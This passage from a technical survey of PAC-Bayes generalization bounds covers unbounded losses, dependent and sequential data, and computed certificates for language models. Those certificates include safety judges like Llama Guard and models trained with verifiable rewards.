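That paper's main aim is to replace the KL divergence with a smaller measure of complexity. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) continues in this direction, deriving a bound from a family of divergences indexed by a number β > 1. It improves on an earlier bound of its kind, but ln(1/δ) stands outside the square root, which makes the bound loose at high confidence. For one of 100 classifiers under a uniform prior, the margin at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is 0.158 at the best β, about twice that of McAllester's bound.

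## When losses are unbounded, data are dependent or the sample keeps growing

The fixed-λ bound assumes a loss in [0, 1], independent examples and a sample size chosen in advance. The first two assumptions are needed only to bound the exponential moment, as Rivasplata and colleagues stress. The third is needed because Markov's inequality controls one random variable, and therefore one sample size.

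### Unbounded losses

Hoeffding's lemma applies only to losses in a bounded interval [a, b]. Without such an interval, the empirical risk may carry no information about the risk. Suppose a predictor loses 10,000·c on one example in 10,000 and nothing on the others, so that its risk is c. About 90% of samples of 1,000 examples contain no example with a loss, and on those samples the empirical risk is 0. Whatever margin a formula adds to the empirical risk, a large enough c makes the formula wrong on all of those samples. A guarantee for unbounded losses therefore needs some other assumption about large losses.

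The exponential moment can be infinite. Suppose the loss ℓ has a Pareto distribution and exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use this distribution as an example of a variable with a finite variance, 3/4, but no finite exponential moment. The average of exp(sℓ) is infinite for every s > 0 because exp(st) grows faster than any power of t. Applying Markov's inequality to the exponential then gives no useful bound on the probability that r lies far above R.

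A risk bound needs the other direction, R − ℓ, whose exponential moment is easier to bound. If the loss is never negative, R − ℓ is at most R, so the average of exp(s(R − ℓ)) is at most exp(sR). This average can be infinite only if the loss has a heavy tail on the negative side, for example if it is minus a Pareto-distributed payoff.

The closest replacement for Hoeffding's lemma is the assumption that every predictor's loss has variance proxy σ². The term λ/(8n) becomes λσ²/(2n), and σ = 1/2 recovers the original bound. With σ = 1, the margin in the running example doubles from 0.062 to 0.123. The user must know σ² beforehand, and no finite sample can confirm it, as the example with the rare large loss shows.

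Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues ask for less. They assume only an upper limit on the log-moment of −ℓ for positive multipliers, and choose the multiplier by splitting the event space. The squared error of a predictor whose errors are standard normal shows what this gains. If Z is the error, the average of exp(sZ²) is infinite from s = 1/2 onwards, so Z² is not sub-Gaussian. But for every s ≥ 0,

ln E[exp(s(1 − Z²))] = s − ½·ln(1 + 2s) ≤ s²,

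which is the limit for a sub-Gaussian variable with proxy 2. A risk bound for this loss therefore goes through as before.

For losses that are never negative, a second moment is enough. Since exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, setting x = sℓ and averaging gives

E[exp(s(R − ℓ))] ≤ exp(s²·E[ℓ²]/2).

Van Erven's low-risk bound rests on the same inequality. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, turn it into a PAC-Bayes bound. For λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

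E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + (λ/(2n))·E_ρ E[ℓ²] + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ, for all ρ at once.

The Pareto loss has mean 1.5 and second moment 3. If all 100 candidates in the running example had this loss distribution, the margin at λ = 71 would be 0.21. Part of that margin is avoidable, because E[ℓ²] measures distance from zero rather than from the mean. This loss is never below 1, and subtracting 1 from it leaves the gap unchanged but lowers the second moment to 1 and the margin to 0.123. The bound also works for the rare large loss, whose second moment is 10,000·c². If that second moment is known to be at most 3, c can be at most 0.017.

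*A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* covers losses whose p-th moment, E[ℓᵖ], is at most m. Alquier's original version of the method caps the loss at a threshold T, applies a bound for losses in [0, T], and adds the expected excess over T, which is at most m/((p − 1)·Tᵖ⁻¹). With a suitable T, the added terms shrink like 1/√n for p = 2 and like n^(−3/4) for p = 4, and the rate approaches 1/n as p grows. In exchange for these rates, the bound multiplies the empirical risk by a factor above 1.

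The note then proposes a refinement that counts losses above T as zero instead of T. Its formula for the discarded part of the risk omits the term T·P(ℓ > T). For the Pareto loss with T = 10, the formula gives 0.005, but the correct value is 0.015. The discarded part is at most m/Tᵖ⁻¹, so correcting the formula changes the constants but not the rates.

The range may also depend on the predictor. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, consider predictors whose output has length at most a_h. They assume that the loss changes by at most L per unit of output, and that it has the same value for every label when the output is zero, as cross-entropy does. The loss of h then lies in an interval of length 2L·a_h, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds its exponential moment by exp(λ²L²a_h²/(2n)). This limit differs between predictors, so the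 average over the prior stays in the bound, and λ/(8n) becomes

(1/λ)·ln E_π[exp(λ²L²a_h²/(2n))].

The new term can be infinite. For a linear predictor with d weights, inputs of length at most 1, L = 1 and a standard normal prior, the average is (1 − λ²/n)^(−d/2) when λ is below √n, and infinite otherwise. With n = 1,000, λ must stay below 31.6. The smallest possible margin in the earlier example, with ten weights and a learned vector of length 3, is then 1.59. If every predictor's loss had a range of 6, as that predictor's does, the margin would be 0.82.

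### Changing the loss instead

Language models are trained on the log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (a token is a word or part of a word). The log-loss has no upper limit, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that it has no well-understood tail either, so an assumption about σ² would be hard to defend. The paper changes the model's predictions. It mixes them with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

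new probability = (1 − α)·(model's probability) + α/V.

No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss is at most log₂(V/α). The difference between the largest and smallest possible loss is log₂(1 + (1 − α)·V/α). With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the maximum loss is 18.9 bits and the difference is 18.8 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the same construction.

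Mixing raises the loss on any token by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)), which is 0.15 bits for α = 0.1 and 0.014 bits for α = 0.01. Reducing α by a factor of 10 widens the range of the loss by only about 3.3 bits, so even a small α gives a usable bound. The guarantee applies to the mixed model, and the original model could still have infinite risk.

If a user tries several values of α on the data and keeps the best, the union bound must also cover that choice. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead sets α by a formula. Let C be the model's complexity per training token, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). In the paper's bound, C multiplies the largest possible loss. Setting α to about C/(1 + C) keeps the sum of that term and the increase in loss from mixing below C·ln V + √(2C). For C = 1/9, the formula gives α = 0.1,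 and the two parts of this limit are 1.2 and 0.47 nats.

### Dependent data

The exponential moment of an average factorises only if the losses are independent. Suppose that a sample of 1,000 examples consists of 100 independent examples, each repeated ten times. For one classifier that guesses by coin toss, the exponential moment at λ = 155 would be at most 20 if all 1,000 examples were independent. It is actually about 8 × 10¹¹, because ten copies of a loss multiply its exponent by ten, whereas ten independent losses would partly cancel. The bound with margin 0.039 therefore fails on 24% of samples instead of at most 5%. In this simple case, using n = 100 restores the guarantee, with a margin of 0.122.

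Real data seldom come with a label saying which examples are copies. Azuma's inequality, which Kazuoki Azuma published in 1967, avoids the question by changing what the bound is about. Let μᵢ be the expected loss on example i given all earlier examples. Given the past, μᵢ − ℓᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to it:

E[exp((λ/n)(μᵢ − ℓᵢ)) | past] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n²)).

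To bound the expected product of all n factors, we average over the last example first, with the others held fixed. This lets us replace the last factor with the bound exp(λ²/(8n²)). We then do the same for each earlier factor, working back to the first. The resulting bound is exp(λ²/(8n)), the same as for independent data. The running sum of the μᵢ − ℓᵢ is a martingale, which means that its expected next change is zero given its past.

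The right-hand side is no worse, but the left-hand side now contains the average of the μᵢ instead of R. With ten copies in a row, nine of every ten losses are known in advance, so μᵢ = ℓᵢ for those. The average of the μᵢ is therefore 0.1·R + 0.9·r, and a margin of 0.039 on this average only guarantees that R is at most r + 0.39.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses Azuma's inequality to treat every token of a training text as a data point, even though each token depends on the ones before it. The bound limits the expected loss on a freshly drawn next token, averaged over the contexts in the training data, and does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts. They approximated it for GPT-2 models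 of different sizes by drawing the next tokens from a larger model, and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence that the quantity is informative, because GPT-2 comes in only four sizes.

Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, which poorly describes a log-loss that could reach 19 bits but rarely does. Finzi and colleagues prove a version with a term Σ for how much the losses actually vary. For a loss with range Δ, the margin becomes Δ·C + Σ·√C instead of Δ·√(C/2). With their typical values of C = 1/9 and Σ = 0.1, and with Δ = ln 50,000, it falls from 2.55 to 1.24 nats, before counting the effects of mixing and compression. Their inequality also has its own tuning parameter, which the user picks from a finite grid K, adding ln|K| to the complexity.

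### A bound for Markov chains

To bound the risk on a fresh example from dependent data, one needs to know how quickly the data forget their past. Karagulyan and Alquier assume that the inputs form a stationary Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current one, and stationary means that every state has the same distribution when viewed on its own. They measure the forgetting by the pseudo-spectral gap, γ. If P is the chain's transition operator and P* is that of the chain run backwards, γ is the largest value over k = 1, 2, 3, … of

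(1 − second-largest eigenvalue of (P*)ᵏPᵏ)/k.

For independent inputs, γ is 1. For a chain that repeats its current state with probability t and otherwise draws a new one, γ is 1 − t². If t = 0.9, γ is 0.19. The chain then stays in a state for ten steps on average, much like the tenfold copies.

For a loss in [0, 1] and any fixed λ below n/10, the bound of Karagulyan and Alquier is

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + 2λ·(1 + 1/(nγ))/(n − 10λ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(λγ), for all ρ at once.

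At the best λ and for large n, the margin depends on n and γ almost entirely through the product nγ, so they call nγ the effective sample size. The constants are large. In the running example with independent inputs, the margin is 0.32, about five times what Hoeffding's lemma gives. With t = 0.9 the margin is 0.97, and reducing it to 0.06 takes about 100,000 observations.

γ is unknown for real data. Earlier work assumed limits on similar constants, and its certificates are wrong if those assumptions are wrong. Karagulyan and Alquier instead estimate γ from the same observations. For a chain with finitely many states, they use an estimator by Wolfer and Kontorovich, which computes γ from the observed transition frequencies. If the estimate is within a relative error ε of γ, the user can replace 1/γ by (1 + ε)/estimate. The probability of a larger error adds to δ.

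The estimate of γ is unreliable when some state is very rare or γ is very small, so the result still requires γ to be at least n^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, the value used in the simulations, and n = 1,000, γ must be at least 0.50, which rules out the chain with t = 0.9. A larger a would admit that chain and hardly change the formula. For chains with infinitely many states, estimating γ requires much stronger assumptions about how the chain moves.

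In simulations with 4 to 100 states and up to 10,000 observations, the bounds with the true and estimated γ were both vacuous for small samples. For larger samples, the bound with the estimated γ was nearly as tight as the one with the true γ, except for chains that moved very slowly.

### A sample that keeps growing

Suppose a team collects examples one at a time, recomputes its certificate after each, and stops when the certificate looks good. The certificate would be valid at any sample size chosen in advance, but here the sample size depends on the data.

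For one fixed coin-tossing classifier and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound fails on about 0.7% of samples of size n = 1,000. The chance that it fails at least once as the sample grows to that size is about 10%, and by a million examples it is about 22%. If the sample keeps growing forever, the bound fails at some point with probability 1, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the gap between empirical and true error eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

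Markov's inequality gives no limit on the largest of infinitely many positive variables, even if each has mean at most 1. Ville's inequality does, if the variables are linked in the right way. A sequence N₁, N₂, … is a supermartingale if the expected next value, given the past, is never more than the current value. For a supermartingale that is never negative and any u > 0,

P(N_t ≥ u for some t) ≤ E[N₁]/u.

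N_t behaves like the wealth of a gambler whose bets are fair or unfavourable and who stops as soon as the wealth reaches u. No stopping rule can raise the expected wealth above its starting value, so applying Markov's inequality to the stopped wealth gives the result. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 krone has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 kroner.

Exponential moments fit this pattern. Put s = λ/n for the multiplier on a single loss. For a fixed predictor, the sequence

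N_t = exp(s·[(R − ℓ₁) + … + (R − ℓ_t)] − s²t/8)

is a supermartingale, because each new example multiplies it by a factor whose mean is at most 1 by Hoeffding's lemma. Averages over a fixed prior keep this property. The change of measure then works as before, and with probability at least 1 − δ

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r_t + s/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(s·t), for all t and all ρ at once,

where r_t is the empirical risk on the first t examples. At t = n, this is exactly the fixed-λ bound. Chugg and colleagues emphasise that validity at all the other sample sizes costs nothing extra. The argument also survives dependence if the μᵢ replace R, since it only ever conditions on the past.

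The catch is that s stays fixed while t grows, so the margin never falls below s/8. Averaging over s with a standard normal density, as in the previous section, removes that floor. The margin becomes

√((1 + 4/t)·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ½·ln(1 + t/4))/(2t)).

Chugg and colleagues omit a factor of 2 in front of the KL divergence and ln(1/δ) in their printed version of this bound, and conclude that it can beat McAllester's bound by a factor of √2. The printed formula is false, since for a coin-tossing classifier with n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it fails with probability more than 50 times the permitted δ.

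A union bound over sample sizes also works, without a supermartingale. In Theorem 16 of their paper, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues let the bound at sample size n fail with probability 6δ/(π²n²), the same weights as in the infinite grids for λ and the prior's variance. The logarithm then grows by 2·ln(πn/√6), or 14.3 at n = 1,000. The next table gives the margins for the running example, whose KL divergence stays at ln 100.

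| Examples so far | One size, fixed in advance | Ville, s = 0.247 | Ville, averaged over s | Union bound over all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.105 |
| 4,000 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that supermartingales save only a logarithmic term, and that their main advantage is in online learning, where later examples depend on earlier ones. That term, 14.3 here, is negligible for a neural network with a KL divergence in the thousands, but in the running example it is almost twice the 7.6 that the bound started with. A team that plans 20 checks in advance can do much better with a union bound over those 20 alone, which adds ln 20 = 3.0 and gives a margin of 0.073 at n = 1,000.

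The Seeger–Langford bound has no such simple supermartingale behind it, because the binary KL divergence is not a sum over examples. Chugg and colleagues handle it by running time backwards, which adds a term that grows like ln ln t, and grouping the sample sizes into blocks loosens the bound further. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point to a tighter result by Jang and co-authors, who used a betting argument for independent data to replace ln ξ(n) with ln √(π(n + 1)). At n = 1,000 this raises the term from 3.84 to 4.03, so a user of the Seeger–Langford bound can check the certificate after every example with little loss of tightness.

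## Guarantees computed for neural networks and language models

For a network with millions of weights, whether a bound is useful usually depends on the KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks by training a normal posterior to minimise the bound, with a grid over the prior's variance. Zhou and co-authors (2019) instead used compression, measuring a network's complexity by the number of bits needed to describe it. Lotfi and co-authors extended this approach to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. To keep the description short, they trained only a low-rank change to the weights, confined to a random subspace.

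### Code length as complexity

A prefix-free code gives each predictor its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. A sequence of fair coin tosses, recorded as bits, begins with a given string of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The sequence can begin with at most one string of the code, so these probabilities sum to at most one. This is Kraft's inequality, and it allows 2⁻ᴸ to be the prior weight of a predictor whose string has L bits. A posterior that puts all its weight on that predictor then has a KL divergence from the prior of L·ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

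The user must fix the code before seeing the sample, but may then use any training method to find a predictor with a short description. An ordinary compressed file is not prefix-free, because nothing marks where it ends. Lamb and colleagues therefore put the file's length in front of it, using a code by Peter Elias that takes

⌊log₂ L⌋ + 2·⌊log₂(⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1

bits for a file of L bits, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down.

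### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues certify judges, which are language models that classify text, usually another model's response, as safe or unsafe. They start from five existing judges from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and adapt each one to each of four benchmarks. They use the same labelled examples for training and for the certificate, with δ = 0.05. They consider two losses, the 0-1 loss and the Brier loss (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label), which gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 cases. The certificates use the exact moment of a 0-1 loss, in the form of Catoni's bound that holds for every λ at once.

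Only the adaptation adds to the code length, because the original judge's weights were fixed before the sample was drawn. This holds only if the original judge never trained on the certification examples, which come from public benchmarks. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any overlap between its training data and these examples.

The usual way to adapt a language model by training few parameters is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. LoRA-XS trains only a small square matrix between fixed factors. TinyLoRA, which Morris and co-authors introduced in 2026, replaces that square matrix with a few trainable numbers that multiply fixed random matrices. Lamb and colleagues add a variant called LoRA-GT, which trains one to four numbers per layer and rounds all of them to multiples of a common scale.

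### One certificate by hand

The Llama Guard 3 judge with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers. With one trainable number per layer and 2 bits per number, the adaptation takes 64 bits. The scale shared by these numbers takes another 16, for a total of 80. The length code for 80 takes 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits. The KL divergence is therefore at most (80 + 11)·ln 2 = 63.1 nats. The real files are slightly longer because they also record the random seed, whether the file is compressed, and which configuration was selected.

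In McAllester's square-root form, the gap is at most

√((63.1 + ln(ξ(n)/δ))/(2n)),

which is 0.210 for the 792 examples of Egida, the smallest benchmark, and 0.011 for the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, the largest. The next table adds an empirical risk of 0.15, chosen for illustration, and compares four forms of the bound.

| Bound | n = 792 | n = 300,567 |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester | 0.360 | 0.161 |
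| Thiemann and colleagues, best λ | 0.423 | 0.159 |
| Catoni, all λ at once | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| Exact moment, union bound over codes | 0.329 | 0.158 |

Across Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the square-root bounds were on average about 0.015 looser than Catoni's, and the bound of Thiemann and colleagues was about 0.069 looser.

They do not use the bound in the last row, which omits the ln ξ(n) term. Omitting the term is valid here by a union bound over the encoded judges, because each posterior puts all its weight on one judge. The term is 3.7 at the smaller sample size and 6.7 at the larger, so omitting it tightens the bound only slightly, but it requires no change to the training. The best λ for Catoni's bound is about 830 for 792 examples and about 18,400 for 300,567, so a single default value would not suit both benchmarks.

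The code length matters more than the form of the bound. Using a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would lengthen the code for the same adaptation from 80 bits to 576. With 792 examples and the same empirical risk, this would raise Catoni's bound from 0.335 to 0.646.

### What the judges achieved

The table shows the range over the five judges for the 0-1 loss, after rounding the weights.

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA, test risk | LoRA-GT, test risk | LoRA-XS, certified risk | LoRA-GT, certified risk |
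|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.961–0.996 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.885–0.965 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.315–0.397 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.213–0.243 | 0.169–0.226 |

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 cases. The table has no certified-risk column for ordinary LoRA because Lamb and colleagues report its certificates as vacuous in every case. A rank-4 LoRA adaptation of the smaller Llama Guard judge takes almost 2 million bits to encode, or 4.6 nats for each BeaverTails example. With that code, reducing the margin to 0.1 in the square-root form would require about 68 million examples. The shortest LoRA code for the same judge has about 810,000 bits. With an empirical risk of 0.15, it would give a bound of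 0.93 on BeaverTails, which is below 1 but well above the 0.5 risk of a coin toss.

Sorting the adaptation methods by code length gave the same order as sorting them by certificate in 39 of the 40 cases. This is only weak evidence that shorter adaptations generalise better, because the certificate's formula includes the code length. The test risks suggest the opposite, since the LoRA judge had a lower test error than the LoRA-GT judge in all 40 cases. However, Lamb and colleagues chose the LoRA settings by test risk, which favours LoRA somewhat. On BeaverTails, getting a certificate near 0.17 to 0.23 means giving up between 2.1 and 6.7 percentage points of accuracy.

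The results tables omit the unadapted judges. An unadapted judge needs no code, so Hoeffding's inequality would certify it on the 792 Egida examples with a margin of only 0.043. Without the unadapted judge's error rate, a reader cannot tell whether an 80-bit adaptation improves the judge enough to offset its 63-nat penalty.

Rounding shortens the code but can raise the empirical risk. Lamb and colleagues prove that it tightens the certificate whenever λ times the increase in empirical risk is at most the saving in KL divergence, where λ is the best value before the extra rounding. In the worked example, going from 4 bits per number to 2 saves 46 nats. With 792 examples, the condition allows an increase in empirical risk of at least 0.044. With 300,567 examples, the best λ is much larger, so the condition allows an increase of only about 0.002. In the experiments, 2 bits gave tighter certificates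 on average on the two small benchmarks, and 4 bits did on the two large ones.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives guarantees for models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer. Unlike a judge, which gives one answer to each input, a model that solves mathematics problems samples its answer at random. The guarantee is a lower bound on the model's expected reward on a new prompt, averaged over its random answers.

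The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the model. At each step, the computer adds independent Gumbel noise to the score of every token and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the noise does not depend on the model.

Zhu and colleagues combine Hoeffding's inequality with the weighted union bound over predictors, so no λ remains in the result. With n prompts, k answers per prompt and a code of L bits, the margin for a reward between 0 and 1 is

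(1 + 1/√k)·√((L·ln 2 + 2·ln L + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

The factor 1 + 1/√k appears because the proof bounds the randomness of the prompts and of the answers separately, which is unnecessary. For a fixed model, the average reward over the k answers to one prompt lies between 0 and 1, its mean is the expected reward, and it is independent of the averages for other prompts. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly to these averages and gives a bound without the extra factor.

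A short code is difficult to reach by reinforcement learning alone, so Zhu and colleagues first train a teacher with ordinary LoRA, starting from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. A student that starts from the same model then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities, using 16 TinyLoRA numbers at each of 249 places in the network. They round these 3,984 numbers to five levels and compress them. The bound's complexity term counts only the student's code, however large the teacher's adaptation was. Training the small adaptation directly by reinforcement learning gave guarantees about 15% lower.

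They measure the average reward on 4,096 prompts with 64 answers each, which adds a sampling error of 0.022 to the margin. The margins below come from putting their sample sizes and code lengths into the formula.

| Task | Prompts | Code length in bits | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
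| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

These margins agree with the published gaps of 6 to 11 percentage points between the student's measured and guaranteed accuracy. Removing the unnecessary factor would reduce the margin for mathematics from 0.109 to 0.099.

Unlike Lamb and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues compare each guarantee with the original model's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 percentage points higher, so on these tasks the training improved accuracy on new prompts from the same source.

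### Coding the training run instead of the weights

Certifying a whole language model is harder than certifying a small adaptation of one, because the length of a code that uses 4 bits per parameter grows in proportion to the model's size. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Requential Coding* by encoding how the model was trained.

The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained student model and the same random seed. At each step the student generates a numbered list of possible training batches. The sender also has a teacher model trained on real data, and picks a batch from the list so that its choice is distributed like a draw from the teacher. The sender transmits only the batch's number. This takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the message is short when the two nearly agree, whatever the size of the student. Both sides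 then train the student on that batch. The receiver can rebuild the final student from these numbers without the teacher.

Qiu and colleagues report code lengths near 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common compute-efficient ratio. Their certificate uses the token-level bound of Finzi and colleagues, whose margin for the smoothed model is C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C, where C is the complexity per token, V is the vocabulary size and Σ is the term for how much the losses vary. With V = 50,257 and Σ = 0.1, the margin is about 2.06 nats per token at 4 bits per parameter and about 0.66 at 1 bit. On a text dataset split into single characters, the margin fell to 0.26 nats for a 247-million-parameter model.

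The proof of this bound replaces the exponential with the factor 1 + s·Aₖ, where s is between 0 and 1, and does not use Hoeffding's lemma. Here Aₖ is the amount by which the actual loss on token k falls below the loss that the model expects, divided by a limit Δ that keeps Aₖ at −1 or above. Each factor is divided by its mean given the earlier tokens, so the rescaled factors each have mean exactly 1, and so does their product. Markov's inequality then applies as before, and the inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ x recovers the expected loss. The number s plays the role of λ, and Qiu and colleagues choose it from a grid of 1,000 equally spaced values, at δ = 0.01. The grid adds 6.9 nats in total, which is negligible for a sample of billions of tokens.

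The certificate applies to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the ordinary way. Like the other token-level bounds, it concerns the next token in contexts from the training text. It also relies on a code that nobody has written out in full, because the sender would have to search through about 2ᴰ batches to send a message of D bits. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the code's expected length. They estimate that for a model with 100 million parameters, the actual length is within 1% of the expected length with 99% probability.

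### Prompts and surrogate models

A user who adapts a language model only by writing a prompt can treat the prompt as the predictor. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text as its prior weight. They first give this model a short description of the task to make sensible prompts more likely. The task is to detect hate speech in online comments, and the guarantees hold with probability 0.9.

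The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best certificate. Its log-probability was −17.4, so its KL divergence was 17.4 nats. With 160 examples, it had a training error of 0.131, a test error of 0.112 and a certified risk of 0.468. A much longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had a lower training error of 0.087 but a higher test error of 0.141. Its log-probability was −83.3, and its bound was 1.63, which is vacuous.

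Madras and colleagues name two bounds for this experiment, neither of which contains a λ. One, by Tolstikhin and Seldin, derives from the exact moment of a 0-1 loss through the Seeger–Langford bound. The other is Madras and colleagues' own theorem for sub-Gaussian losses. For a single prompt, the weighted union bound with Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.131 + √((17.4 + ln 10)/320) = 0.379, which is tighter than the published figure. Both figures assume a sample size fixed in advance, but the search algorithm tests promising prompts on more examples. A strict certificate would need to allow for that, for example with a bound that holds at all sample sizes.

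Unlike these methods, *Bound to Disagree* can certify a large network already trained in the usual way. It uses a surrogate, a simpler model with a good certificate of its own. For the 0-1 loss, whenever the large model is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so the large model's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the probability of disagreement. Measuring disagreement requires fresh examples but no labels.

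Suppose the surrogate is the LoRA-GT judge, which has a certified risk of 0.169 on BeaverTails, and an ordinary LoRA judge disagrees with it on 8% of 10,000 fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.012 to the disagreement rate, so the LoRA judge's risk is at most 0.169 + 0.08 + 0.012 = 0.261 with probability at least 0.9. The LoRA judge's own code would give no useful bound. The bound of 0.261 is still well above the LoRA judge's test error of about 0.14, because the method treats every disagreement as an error by the LoRA judge, even when only the surrogate is wrong.

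*Bound to Disagree* applies the method to image classifiers and to the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2. Its surrogates come from model compression, PAC-Bayes training and sample compression. The square-root bounds for these surrogates contain no λ, and the PAC-Bayes bound uses Maurer's moment calculation. In sample compression, a small part of the training set determines the predictor, and the rest serves as a test set. A union bound over all possible choices of the small part replaces the code length. If 10 of 1,000 examples determine the predictor, the margin is 0.183.

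### The case for a held-out test set

A user who can spare some labelled examples often gets a better certificate by testing on them. Lamb and colleagues set aside 196 Egida examples for testing, and the ordinary LoRA judges had error rates between 0.087 and 0.112 on them. The binary KL bound for a fixed predictor, combined with a union bound over the six LoRA settings compared for each judge, gives upper bounds of 0.16 to 0.19 on their risks. The best PAC-Bayes certificate on Egida is 0.360, for a judge with a higher test error.

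Lamb and colleagues reply that testing uses up data that could have been used for training. They compared PAC-Bayes certificates with held-out bounds while varying the share of the training data held out. With very small shares, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bounds became tighter at a share of about 10% on these two benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 0.03 of each other. PAC-Bayes therefore has an advantage only when the sample is small and users cannot hold out a tenth of it.

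Their second reply is that a held-out bound depends only on the measured error and the number of test examples, so it is the same for a judge with a code of 1,000 bits and one with a code of 1,000,000 bits if they make equally many mistakes. A PAC-Bayes certificate shows how much each extra bit raises the bound, which can guide the design of an adaptation. But following that guidance doesn't necessarily produce a better judge. When Lamb and colleagues chose settings for one judge by the tightest certificate, its average test risk over the four benchmarks was 0.217, compared with 0.209 when they chose by the error on a held-out tenth of the data.

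### When the data change

Neither the certificates in this section nor a held-out test covers a change in the data distribution. The judges' certificates hold only if the prompts, the model that answers them, its system prompt and its sampling settings stay the same. The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B and those in Aegis from Mistral-7B, so the certificates do not apply to a judge that monitors a newer model.

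If a fraction ε of the examples changes, the risk can rise by as much as ε, so even a small change can matter. Egida's responses come from a mixture of ten models. If each supplied a tenth of the examples, a judge with a risk of 0.36 on the mixture could misclassify every response from one model and 29% of the responses from the others. If a user then deployed only that one model, the judge would always be wrong, even though the certificate was correct.

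The remedy is a labelled sample from the new distribution. If the predictor was chosen without that sample, its code length no longer matters, and Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed predictor is enough. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students this way on the other three tasks. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the original model's measured accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations. The student trained on mathematics improved on all three other tasks, by up to 25.9 percentage points. The guarantee for the database student on mathematics was 4.0 points below the original model's accuracy.
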